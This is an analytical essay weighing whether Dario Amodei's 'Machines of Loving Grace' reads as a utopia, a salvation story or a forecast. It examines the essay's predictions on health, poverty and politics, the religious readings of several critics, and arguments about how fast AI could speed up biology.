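# Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace": secular utopia or eschatology?

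## What the essay predicts and what it disclaims

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about the good that advanced artificial intelligence could do. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. He trained as a biophysicist. He worked on measuring the activity of neural circuits for his doctorate at Princeton, then studied cancer cells at Stanford before moving into AI in 2014. He became vice president of research at OpenAI, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former senior members of OpenAI.

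Amodei announced the essay on 11 October 2024. It is about 15,000 words long, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, an article on the technology site Tom's Guide. He begins by saying that people take him for a pessimist because Anthropic does so much research on the dangers of AI, but that he thinks most people underestimate the benefits as badly as they underestimate the risks.

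The essay describes the benefits of AI in a world where everything goes right, so Amodei sets aside accidents, misuse and AI systems that escape human control. (In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it the "dream" of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks.) The objection that things may well go wrong therefore doesn't contradict him. He claims that, given AI of a certain power and reasonably good management of it, certain things could follow within five to ten years. He calls these predictions guesses, expects to have got plenty wrong, and offers the essay as a starting point for a group of experts who could do the job better.

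### Powerful AI, and how fast it would work

Amodei uses *powerful AI* to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do with a computer, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train the model can run millions of copies, each perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a human, on separate tasks or the same one. Amodei sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He avoids the more common term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because he finds it imprecise and loaded with hype.

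The five to ten years in his predictions start when such a system exists. In 2024 he thought this could happen "as early as 2026" or take much longer, and he set the question of dates aside. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power, held for another year or two. So by his own reckoning the five to ten years had not yet begun.

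Amodei rejects two extreme views of how much a country of geniuses could do in that time. One is the Singularity, at least in the sense of AI transforming the world within seconds or days by building ever better AI and solving every problem at once. He objects that hardware takes time to build, experiments take time to run, and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He expects AI to help create its successors, but thinks this will affect the rest of science less than people imagine. He finds it just as implausible that data and social obstacles already set the pace of progress and extra intelligence would add almost nothing.

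Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He applies the idea to intelligence. The *marginal returns to intelligence* are how much faster people or machines finish a task when they apply more intelligence to it and everything else stays the same. Whatever still slows the task down is a *limiting factor*. Amodei names the speed of the physical world, lack of data, complexity, human constraints such as laws and habits, and physical law. This scheme largely explains why he is much more confident in his predictions when the obstacles are technical than when the obstacle is other people.

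### Biology and health

Amodei's boldest prediction is that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the *compressed 21st century*. He means AI that does the biologist's whole job, from inventing new instruments to designing experiments and telling human assistants or robots which ones to run. He describes the most common misreading of his view as the idea that he means software that helps biologists analyse their data. He is very sceptical, however, that anyone could get a hundred years of progress in a single year.

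Amodei uses this to derive a list of what medicine might achieve. He admits that he has no rigorous method for producing the list and that it will "almost certainly prove wrong in the details". The reservations in the right-hand column are his.

| Area | What Amodei expects | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant hospital strains could hold out; worldwide eradication also depends on poverty and inequality |
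| Cancer | Cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening could prevent most of it, and a successor to the gene-editing tool CRISPR may cure most of it in living people | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to go |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means once scientists understand the cause | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
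| Diabetes, obesity, heart disease, autoimmune disease and others | Improved treatment | He thinks most, though not all, are easier than cancer |
| "Biological freedom" | People fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction | Equal access is an open question |
| Ageing | Human lifespan doubles to 150 | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the 5 to 10 years |

Amodei's figure of 150 extends a trend in life expectancy, which he says rose from about 40 to about 75 over the 20th century. Life expectancy is the average age at death under current death rates, while maximum lifespan is the greatest age that members of a species reach. The word "lifespan" can obscure this difference.

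Once human lifespan reaches 150 years, Amodei writes, humanity may reach *escape velocity*, the point at which medicine extends life faster than people age. Most people alive today could then live as long as they want, though he adds that there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". He forecasts the end of most infectious disease with more confidence than escape velocity, which he raises only as a possibility that depends on the lifespan prediction, itself among the more speculative on his list. On an aggressive timeline, he thinks the predictions on the list could come true 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036.

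### Neuroscience and mental health

Amodei expects neuroscience to accelerate in the same way, for the same reasons. He guesses that medicine could cure or prevent most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder, but notes that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He is much less certain about conditions that seem to stem from the brain's structure, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, though he is instinctively optimistic about them too.

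Amodei's predictions extend beyond illness. People could get help with ordinary short temper, anxiety or trouble concentrating. They could also spend more of their lives in the extraordinary moments of creative inspiration, compassion, transcendence or love that some people already have. This is probably the prediction furthest from the usual work of a health ministry.

Amodei deliberately leaves out mind uploading, the idea of copying the pattern of a person's brain into software. He considers it almost certainly possible in principle, but he expects technical and social difficulties to keep it outside the essay's 5-to-10-year window, even with powerful AI.

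### Poverty

Amodei is less confident that AI can address inequality and economic growth than that it can invent technologies, because economies are complex and full of human constraints such as corruption. For poor countries, he is most hopeful about getting medicine to people. Public health campaigns have wiped out smallpox and nearly wiped out polio, and he thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He suggests that a good goal would be for the developing world to be substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today.

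Amodei describes what he calls a dream scenario for income, in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. Sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 of output per person, would then reach China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Growth of 20% a year multiplies income about sixfold in ten years, which is roughly the gap between the two, but only two and a half times in five, so the claim holds only near the longer end of that range. Amodei says that none of this will happen by default. He also worries that some people will refuse the new technologies and fall further behind, but he rules out forcing them. He would consider it "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest.

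### Peace and governance

Amodei is least confident about politics. He expects AI to improve health more or less by its nature, but he sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace, because AI can help both sides of a conflict. If anything, the early signs worry him, since autocrats would want the better propaganda and surveillance that AI could provide. He describes the triumph of liberal democracy as not guaranteed and "perhaps not even likely".

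This part of the essay reads more like a strategy than a prediction. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use that lead to gain military superiority and would offer a share of the benefits to any country that supports its aims. Within countries, he hopes that AI tools that governments cannot censor would help dissidents, and that AI could make courts less biased and public services easier to use. He grants that these ideas are vague and may be "unrealistically utopian".

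That is a serious concession. Amodei claims least about politics, yet much of the good society he describes depends on it, including whether the poor ever receive the cures.

### Work and meaning

Amodei does not place the last area, work and meaning, on the same scale as the others. He says the question is fuzzier, though he is not necessarily more pessimistic about it, and he treats it briefly because he has no clear answers. He doubts that people will find their activities pointless just because a machine does them better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything now, and he thinks meaning comes mainly from relationships.

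He worries more about how people will earn a living. For a while, humans would keep their jobs by doing the parts that AI does badly or expensively. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the current economic system stops making sense. He suspects a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He also mentions an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people based on some judgment derived from human values. He does not predict which arrangement will be adopted, or that any will work.

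### Four reasons for usually keeping quiet

Amodei also explains why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits before, and why they would keep talking mostly about its risks. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas what people do now can greatly change the size of the risks, so work on the risks makes more difference. He also thinks an AI company that dwells on the benefits can seem to be spreading propaganda or distracting the public from the dangers, and that promoting one's own business too much is "bad for your soul".

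A third reason is grandiosity. He dislikes how many public figures in AI, including heads of companies, talk about the world after advanced AI as if it were their personal mission to bring it about "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, or to see practical technical goals "in essentially religious terms". The last reason is what he calls "sci-fi" baggage. Talk of uploaded minds and space exploration puts most people off and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He objects here to the tone, but he thinks uploading, for example, is almost certainly possible in principle.

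He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear alone is not enough to motivate people, who also need something to hope for.

The passages on propaganda and grandiosity show that Amodei anticipated two of the main criticisms of the essay, that it is promotion and that it is religion presented in technical terms. Anticipating these criticisms does not answer them, because a chief executive who dislikes propaganda still gains if readers come to believe in what his company is building, and a writer can warn against religious language and then slip into it. But the disclaimers are good evidence that in October 2024 he wanted readers to take the essay as a description of practical goals.

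### Utopia, eschatology and three separate questions

The dispute is over whether the essay describes a utopia or an eschatology, two words that people often use loosely. A *utopia* is a picture of a much better society, with no claim that history must lead there. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which gave the genre its name, describes an island where people hold their property in common and work six hours a day. More ends by saying that he would like to see many of the island's customs in Europe but hardly expects to.

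An *eschatology* is a doctrine about where history is heading, how it ends and who is saved. In the Christian teaching of the Last Judgment, for example, Christ returns, the dead rise, and he separates the saved from the damned. Believers hold that this will happen, rather than proposing it as a way to make society better.

A secular utopia and an eschatology can promise much the same goods. Either could include an end to sickness, so the table of health predictions alone cannot show which one Amodei wrote. They differ in what they claim about history. Amodei's condition "if everything goes right" seems closer to More's utopia, but More gave no dates, while Amodei gives a period of years and a figure for cancer deaths. The essay could therefore also be a forecast.

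The essay raises three separate questions: whether it has the form of a salvation story, whether its author is moved by a religious kind of hope, and whether its predictions are well founded. Comparing the text with other salvation stories settles the first. The second calls for evidence about Amodei himself, including his life and what he has said elsewhere. The third requires biology and economics, and ultimately seeing what happens. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A doctor's prognosis, for example, can be right or wrong whether or not the doctor prays for the patient.

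## The case that the essay is a salvation story

Readers who find a salvation story in the essay take most of their evidence from the title and roughly the last page, where Amodei stops estimating and explains what the future he describes means to him. These passages are a small part of the essay's 15,000 words, but authors often put what they care about most into titles and endings.

### The title

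Amodei took his title from Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". His first footnote links to the poem, but he never discusses it. Erik Davis (2026), who writes about technology and spirituality, tells the poem's history in an essay also called *Machines of Loving Grace*. Brautigan wrote it during a brief residency at the California Institute of Technology. In 1967 the Diggers, a group of anarchist street-theatre activists in San Francisco, mimeographed the poem and gave the copies away.

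In the poem's three short stanzas, mammals and computers live together in a "cybernetic meadow", deer stroll past computers as if they were flowers, and people are finally "free of our labors" and back among the other animals, while the machines watch over them all. This is close to the Garden of Eden, which Adam and Eve leave for a life of toil. In Christian theology, grace is the favour that God shows to people who have not earned it. Brautigan also interrupts each stanza with an aside, "the sooner the better!", "right now, please!" and "it has to be!" Believers who expect the end of history often have the same urgency and certainty.

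But each stanza of Brautigan's poem begins with "I like to think", which is how people introduce a daydream. "It has to be!" could be a prophecy, a plea or a joke about people who make prophecies. Davis thinks the central question is "how ironic is this poem?" He finds this hard to answer for anything by Brautigan, who often hid satire or despair behind a naive manner. Davis adds, though, that Brautigan was enthusiastic about parts of the hippie dream at the time.

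Davis also describes a way of thinking that lets the poem be read without a god. Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback, and many hippies took from it the idea that people, animals and machines all belong to one network. Davis counts the Diggers' mimeograph among the poem's loving machines because it let people give writing away. This reading fits the poem's meadow and forest better than its last two lines, in which the machines watch over everyone else.

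Amodei may not have had any of this in mind. The commentator Richard D North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, thinks the title is either lightly ironic or a giveaway of Amodei's "deep dreaminess". Amodei may also simply have wanted a famous phrase about kindly computers, and this is the most famous one. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger reports on his blog, Continuations, that he asked Claude for fun which person or entity it most associates with "loving grace", and it answered Jesus Christ. This suggests that the phrase has religious associations in the writing that language models learn from, but it doesn't show why Amodei chose it.

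### The last page

The essay's ending is better evidence. Amodei suspects that everyone who sees his predictions come true will be surprised by their own reaction. He means their reaction to seeing old ideals "materialize in front of us all at once", rather than the pleasure of using the new technologies, and he thinks many people "will be literally moved to tears". In the Book of Revelation, God comes to live among people and wipes away their tears, and death and pain are no more. The tears have different causes, but both scenes show people witnessing the fulfilment of a very old hope, which a plain forecast of cancer deaths would have no reason to include.

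Amodei then argues that this future is where people's ordinary moral beliefs lead. Hardly anyone disputes that children shouldn't die of preventable disease. From there it is easy to argue that everyone's children deserve the same protection, and then that people should work together to provide it. Similarly, he moves from the belief that people who hurt others should be punished to the belief that punishment should be consistent. He thinks such intuitions add up, while destructive impulses mostly don't, and that these intuitions eventually lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. "This is where humanity was already headed", he writes, and AI could make "the destination clearer".

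The most important passage for the salvation reading is the one where Amodei compares his idea to the "arc of the moral universe", because there he makes a claim about where history is heading, as an eschatology does. The image goes back to a sermon by the 19th-century minister Theodore Parker, and Martin Luther King made it famous. Earlier, in the part on politics, Amodei hopes that a lasting lead for the democracies could bring an "eternal 1991", in which Francis Fukuyama's idea of a final triumph of liberal democracy comes true after all.

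But Amodei qualifies the claim in the same sentence. He writes that humanity was headed there "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and a tendency can fail. The passage is also in tension with his view that AI can help autocrats as well as democrats, which leaves it unclear why AI would bring humanity to democracy any sooner. Amodei doesn't reconcile the two. The part on politics is longer and more carefully argued, so it is probably the better guide to what he would defend if pressed, but readers will remember the last page.

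The essay ends by calling this future "a thing of transcendent beauty" that "we" may play a small role in making. People also call music transcendent, so the word alone is weak evidence that the essay is a salvation story.

### Benevolent rulers in the background

On the same page, Amodei mentions two works of fiction. One is *The Player of Games*, a novel in Iain M. Banks's series about the Culture, an interstellar society with no poverty and little need for work. Banks's notes on the Culture, which a commenter quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), describe an automated civilisation in which human labour is indistinguishable from play. In the novel, a man from the Culture travels to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through an elaborate game, and he beats the emperor at it. Amodei takes the victory to show that the Culture's values win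 even in a contest that favours ruthlessness. In a footnote, he admits to breaking his own rule against science fiction.

Amodei doesn't mention that the Culture is run by vastly superior artificial intelligences called Minds, which are mostly kind. Wenger points out that readers who don't know the books could take the passage to be simply about values. The plot strengthens this point, because the Culture's machines manoeuvre the hero into the contest and use his victory to bring the empire down. The Culture's values win with a good deal of help from superior beings.

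The other work is a "well-known post" by the blogger Scott Alexander. Amodei doesn't give its title, but he says its thesis is that competition defeats itself and tends to lead to a compassionate, cooperative society. Wenger calls it a story. It is almost certainly Alexander's parable *The Goddess of Everything Else*. In it, the Goddess of Cancer orders all living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, shows them that they can obey this order better by cooperating, and so cells join into bodies, animals into packs and hives, and warring tribes into civilisations. In her last appearance, the rival promises "transcendence of everything mortal" and a galaxy of billions of beings "ruled over by omnibenevolent angels". By then, humans have lost the nature that the Goddess of Cancer gave them, and they leave for the stars.

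Amodei refers to a poem, a novel and a parable, and in all three, people end up in the care of benevolent beings far above them. This pattern is the best support for Wenger's view that under a "veneer of rational argument" the essay has "a deep longing for a submission to gods". Wenger argues that people can no longer appeal to the old gods about war, disease and the climate, so they want to build new ones, and that Amodei offers his readers the small role of helping to create them. He is sympathetic, and writes that he too sometimes feels overwhelmed by systems that no single person can understand or change, and that people most want divine intervention in such moments. But he objects that they would be giving up their own responsibility, and that gods "may be impossible to get rid of".

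The body of the essay supports Wenger's reading much less than the references do. The AI Amodei describes there is more like a brilliant employee, who takes on a task and asks for clarification when necessary. He doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to an AI, even if it could do the job, and he says he is not proposing to replace judges. The main exception comes in his discussion of work, where he mentions an economy of AI systems in which people would live much as they do in Brautigan's last stanza. But he offers this only as one possibility and never says he longs for it. Wenger has found a real pattern in the references, but it doesn't establish what Amodei wants, because someone can admire the Culture's fairness without wanting its rulers.

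### Idolatry and secular religion

Ted Peters, an emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, is more interested in where readers place their trust than in Amodei's feelings. In the fourth part of his series *Technological Salvation?* (2026), he arranges the debate as a thesis, an antithesis and a synthesis. The thesis is that powerful AI will bring utopia and that transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology with technology, will bring everlasting life. Peters's first example is Amodei, who, he writes, "throws open the gates of a utopian city on a hill". He also quotes the passage about tears in full.

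The antithesis is the charge of idolatry. Peters attributes it to traditional believers, who hold that technology cannot deliver utopia or eternal life and that expecting it to puts human achievement in God's place. His synthesis comes from theologians who regard technical skill as a gift from God, to be used for God's purposes. On that view, a Christian could welcome nearly every cure on Amodei's list. Peters himself calls the warnings against an ideology of technological salvation sound advice in the second part of the series (2025), and in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* he describes the "tacit worship of technology" as a subtle form of idolatry.

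Peters's thesis is broader than Amodei's essay. It covers uploaded minds, which Amodei leaves out, and a promise of everlasting life, which he does not make. The charge of idolatry also depends on there being a God whose place technology could take, and many of Amodei's readers don't believe there is one. A secular reader can still ask whether people are trusting AI to solve problems that they would have to solve among themselves. Amodei would probably accept that question, because he tells readers in his section on politics that they will have to fight for a good outcome.

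The philosopher Émile Torres makes the accusation without drawing on theology. Suzanne van Geuns, who teaches religious studies at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes Torres's position in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (August 2026). Torres traces the belief in a coming age of machine intelligence to a group of 20th-century atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that religion used to provide. They made a substitute, which Torres calls a "secular religion" and sums up as "just like Christianity". Torres means to expose a disguised faith among the people who build AI, who think that logic and science guide them. In an essay with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres also argues that the ideologies behind AI development have their roots in eugenics. Van Geuns adds that Torres grew up among evangelical Christians who expected the apocalypse, and later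 took part in the pursuit of advanced AI before turning against it. This background could help Torres notice resemblances between the two worlds, or lead Torres to see too many.

Van Geuns also uses the term "secular religion", but not as an accusation. She groups Amodei with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto repeats "we believe" like a creed. She calls Amodei the least exuberant of the three, but thinks his claim about where humanity was already headed carries the same message, that history is about to enter a new stage. She calls the term "not a gotcha but a guidepost", meaning that scholars can use it to find where religious forms still have influence. She doubts that trying to rescue people from delusion teaches anyone much.

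She finds that work in what she calls a handover. Promoters of a new age have to describe the old one as preparation for it. Her historical example is Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" and hoped in 1904 that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Galton wanted science to take over religion's authority, which meant treating religion as a forerunner of science. Altman similarly describes earlier generations' achievements as scaffolding. Companies then train models on humanity's shared writing and pictures and sell access to the result, so intelligence that used to belong to societies passes to systems with owners.

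This reading accounts for Amodei's last page better than Torres's does, because it explains why he says that AI will take people where they were already going. That claim presents the new age as a continuation of the Enlightenment, which gives readers who value the Enlightenment a reason to welcome it. Van Geuns does overstate Amodei's position when she has him say that intelligence will eventually get around all but the most absolute physical limits. He writes that the other obstacles may "never fully dissolve".

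Davis's criticism of the essay doesn't rely on religious terms. He sees a "soft transhumanism" in it, in which AI may end mental illness and let people remake themselves, freeing each person to be all they can be. He credits Amodei with hedging "all his bets", but he can no longer imagine these benefits outweighing the harms, since whatever speeds up cancer research tenfold would do the same for scams, surveillance and weapons. That is an objection to Amodei's prediction, and it applies whether or not the essay is a salvation story.

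### Norman Cohn's five marks

All these readers rely on resemblance, and almost any hopeful text resembles a religious one in some way. Norman Cohn's history *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) offers a stricter test. Cohn studied movements in medieval Europe, many of them among the rootless poor, that expected God to remake the world in their own lifetime. The name for such beliefs, millenarianism, comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but Cohn uses it for any movement that pictures salvation as collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous.

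By *collective*, Cohn means that the faithful enjoy salvation as a group. Amodei's future is collective in a wider sense, because he wants the cures to reach "everyone's children", whatever their parents think of AI. People who refuse the new technologies come closest to being left out, but he treats them as a problem to solve and expects most to accept the technologies eventually. His future is also *terrestrial*, which for Cohn means on this earth and not in heaven. The essay promises no resurrection and offers nothing to people who die before the cures arrive.

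*Imminent* means both soon and sudden. The compressed 21st century was soon for readers in 2024, though Amodei leaves the starting date open. His phrase "all at once" also describes a sudden change, but he rejects the Singularity.

A public health campaign can also have these three of the five marks. In 1967 the World Health Organization stepped up its effort to eradicate smallpox and gave itself about ten years. The campaign sought a benefit for everyone, on this earth and soon, yet nobody calls it a millenarian movement. A defender of Amodei can fairly object that if these marks are enough, then any serious hope for less disease and death counts as religious. The case therefore depends on the other two marks.

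*Total* means that salvation utterly transforms life on earth, and that the result is "no mere improvement on the present but perfection itself". Amodei's essay fits the first half of this definition. It covers the body, the mind, poverty, government and work, and its aims go beyond public health to include more frequent moments of transcendence. But he rejects the second half. "It won't be a perfect world", he writes of the developing countries, and adds that those who are behind won't fully catch up. In another footnote he expects a few readers to find his picture "pretty tame", and replies that tame is good because people can only take so much change at once.

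Cohn's last mark, *miraculous*, requires that salvation come about "by, or with the help of, supernatural agencies". The essay does not meet this requirement literally, since Amodei denies that intelligence is magic and lists things it cannot do, such as travel faster than light, predict a chaotic system far ahead or speed up a cell culture. A reader who finds a salvation story in the essay has to argue that AI takes the place of a supernatural agent without being one, which is plausible in some passages. When Amodei considers rebuilding the brains of adult psychopaths, for instance, he proposes no method and is very uncertain that it is possible, but his "instinct is to be optimistic about what AI can invent here". AI has the role there that a miracle would have in another kind of story. In most of the part on biology, however, he gives reasons for expecting more discoveries, and those reasons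 can be judged like the reasons for any other prediction.

The need for human effort is a weaker objection to this reading than it looks. Amodei's defenders can also point out that he says his future would take "a huge amount of effort and struggle by many brave and dedicated people", while someone who waits for a miracle doesn't need to struggle. But Cohn's definition allows for supernatural help as well as supernatural action, and the movements he describes worked extremely hard. In 1096 thousands of poor people sold what they had, walked across Europe and set out to take Jerusalem. They were confident that God had chosen them to succeed, whereas Amodei writes of his own future, "I don't know if this world is realistic".

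Cohn did not think the tradition ended when people stopped expecting miracles. According to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, he found medieval fantasies under the pseudo-scientific surface of Nazism and Stalinism. So Amodei's essay could still belong to the tradition even though it contains no miracle. But the essay mostly lacks the features that Cohn thought these ideologies shared with the medieval movements. They included a chosen race or class that was bound to triumph, enemies with immense and frightening powers, a refusal to accept the limits of human nature, and prophecies that believers considered infallible. Amodei does want to push back the limits of human nature, including ageing and bad temper. He also wants democracies to prevail over autocracies, but he offers the autocracies a bargain and thinks his own side may well lose. He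 expects many of his predictions to be wrong.

### Whether a disclaimer can settle the matter

Amodei's warning against seeing practical goals in religious terms doesn't determine the form of his essay. A poet who says he dislikes sonnets can still write one, and readers can recognize it as a sonnet. Readers can likewise compare Amodei's last page with his warning and conclude that he ignored his own advice there.

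Unlike his dislike of prophets, Amodei's statements of doubt count against the salvation reading, because they are part of what he predicts. If a preacher said that the Last Judgment was a statistical tendency, that it might prove unrealistic and that the details were almost certainly wrong, his congregation would have good reason to think he was no longer preaching it.

Amodei's hedges count for less on the last page, where he hedges once about the direction of history and then writes of a destination, tears and transcendent beauty. The salvation reading is right about the mood of that page, and right that Amodei gives history a direction there. It is much weaker as an account of the whole essay, because most of its evidence comes from the title and the last page, and his predictions about disease don't depend on either.

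## The case that the essay is a forecast

Amodei bases his predictions about disease on an argument about how biologists make discoveries. If the essay is a forecast, this argument is the part that matters, and readers can check it whatever they think of the essay's last page.

### How a century fits into a decade

Amodei starts by considering the marginal returns to intelligence, which are close to zero in some fields. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better. Lack of data is one of his five limiting factors, most of which weaken over time. For example, intelligence can't supply the missing data, but it can help build a bigger accelerator to collect more.

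Amodei writes that a tiny number of discoveries in biology, about one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. These tools matter so much because they get around the limiting factors. A better microscope, for instance, produces data nobody had before.

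Amodei argues that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, a claim he calls crucial. He gives three reasons. The same few people often make several of the discoveries, which suggests skill rather than random search. Many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. And many began as cheap side projects, so a shortage of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

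At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei doesn't go further because some experiments have to follow others, and each takes time. A hundred years of progress in one year would require almost everything to work the first time, including animal experiments and new laboratory equipment. He is more open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because running experiments in parallel can produce many more results, even though it can't shorten the minimum delay.

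Amodei's three reasons are suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers who make several discoveries may also have the best laboratories, and people are more likely to remember neglected ideas that eventually worked than ones that deserved neglect. Also, if the big discoveries drive half of progress and only that half speeds up tenfold, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times as fast, which gives 27 to 55 years of progress in five to ten years. Amodei gets his higher figure by assuming that everything else "mostly follows from" the discoveries. The rest does follow, but slowly. For example, scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA, and regulators first approved a treatment that uses it in late 2023. At that pace, a discovery from the third year of powerful AI would reach patients after Amodei's decade had ended.

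### What his defenders add

Ralph Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, praises the essay for offering specifics grounded in science, unlike the predictions of OpenAI's Sam Altman. He rejects the view that it is just a sales pitch. Losey is a lawyer and says he cannot explain the essay's neuroscience, so he is vouching for Amodei's credentials and manner.

His point about specifics is good, though. Amodei states his premises, names what could slow things down and gives figures, so a critic can say which step is wrong. The predictions can also fail. If powerful AI arrived in 2028 and cancer deaths had fallen by only 30% ten years later, Amodei would have been badly wrong. He could still defend the forecast by saying that the AI of 2028 didn't meet his definition, or that not everything had gone right. The second defense is the bigger weakness, because something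 always goes wrong in ten years.

In *AI #86* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls "Machines of Loving Grace" a "mostly good essay" about what people could do with powerful AI if they had years of relative normality in which to use it. Years of relative normality are a large assumption for a world with millions of genius-level AIs.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in more detail that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. They estimate that each year human research effort grows by about 4%, while the research effort AI can supply grows at least 25-fold. Their model includes two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With both included, a century of progress in ten years would take a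 600-fold rise in total research effort. They raise this requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario, which begins once AI matches human researchers, produces a ten-million-fold rise. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is "more likely than not".

This supports Amodei's general idea much better than his predictions about medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse average over all technology, and they point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation-based fields could supply the century of progress even if medicine made none. They name drug development as an area where slow or expensive experiments would hold AI back. But they also make an argument Amodei could use. If thinking becomes abundant while experiments stay expensive, scientists could put the equivalent of millions of years of work into choosing the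 most useful experiments and analysing the results.

### Is intelligence what biology lacks?

In *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, Benjamin Riley (2024) mocks the idea of marginal returns to intelligence, which he thinks reflects a capitalist view of intellectual work. He complains that Amodei quickly lists a few limits before writing some 10,000 words on benefits, and points out that the language models of the time struggled with simple counting.

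The remark about counting looks weaker now than when it was made. The complaint about capitalism concerns where the idea came from, and a public laboratory could use the idea just as well. Economists also take the question seriously. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University opens a paper on AI with the passage that Riley ridicules, though that doesn't mean he accepts Amodei's answer. Riley's point about the limits is stronger. Amodei uses them to explain why he expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one, but he never uses them to estimate how long any particular cure would take.

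Another objection, which Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, is that intelligence has an optimum. On this view, becoming more intelligent is like "making the ball rounder", and past a certain point the gains are tiny. Even if this is true, it weakens Amodei's argument only a little, because his tenfold claim depends mainly on having many more good researchers, and a million copies of an excellent biologist would be enough.

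A lack of good data is a more serious problem. Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, finds Amodei's vision inspiring but thinks many of the bottlenecks in biology are "biophysical, rather than computational". Human cells divide about once a day. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a gene from a plant will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to try it. McCarty also quotes a researcher whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment. He thinks scientists need faster experiments and better measurements before they can get the most out of AI. One of his suggestions is to replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in less than ten.

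Amodei's best evidence that AI can overcome such problems is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, though he admits it is a narrow tool. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) explains why AlphaFold's success may be hard to repeat. The program learned from a huge public collection of clean, standardised protein structures, which biologists had spent decades measuring. Nobody has an equivalent collection for cancer, which is more than 200 different diseases.

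Amodei expects AI to run the experiments and produce the missing data itself. That answers the objection that AI can only analyse what people give it, but the experiments would still take time. One participant in a forum discussion, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that this overstates the delay, because AI would soon develop nanotechnology, or at least humanlike robots, and these would speed up experiments at least tenfold. Robots might well remove much of the manual work and troubleshooting that McCarty describes, but they wouldn't make a tumour grow faster.

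### Clinical trials

Testing drugs on people is the slowest step. Amodei argues that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need enormous trials to detect such a small benefit. The statistics support him, since by the usual standards a trial needs about 250 deaths to detect a drug that cuts the death rate by 30%, but only about ten for one that cuts it by 90%. He notes that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and he thinks his timetable allows for a few attempts at about a year per drug.

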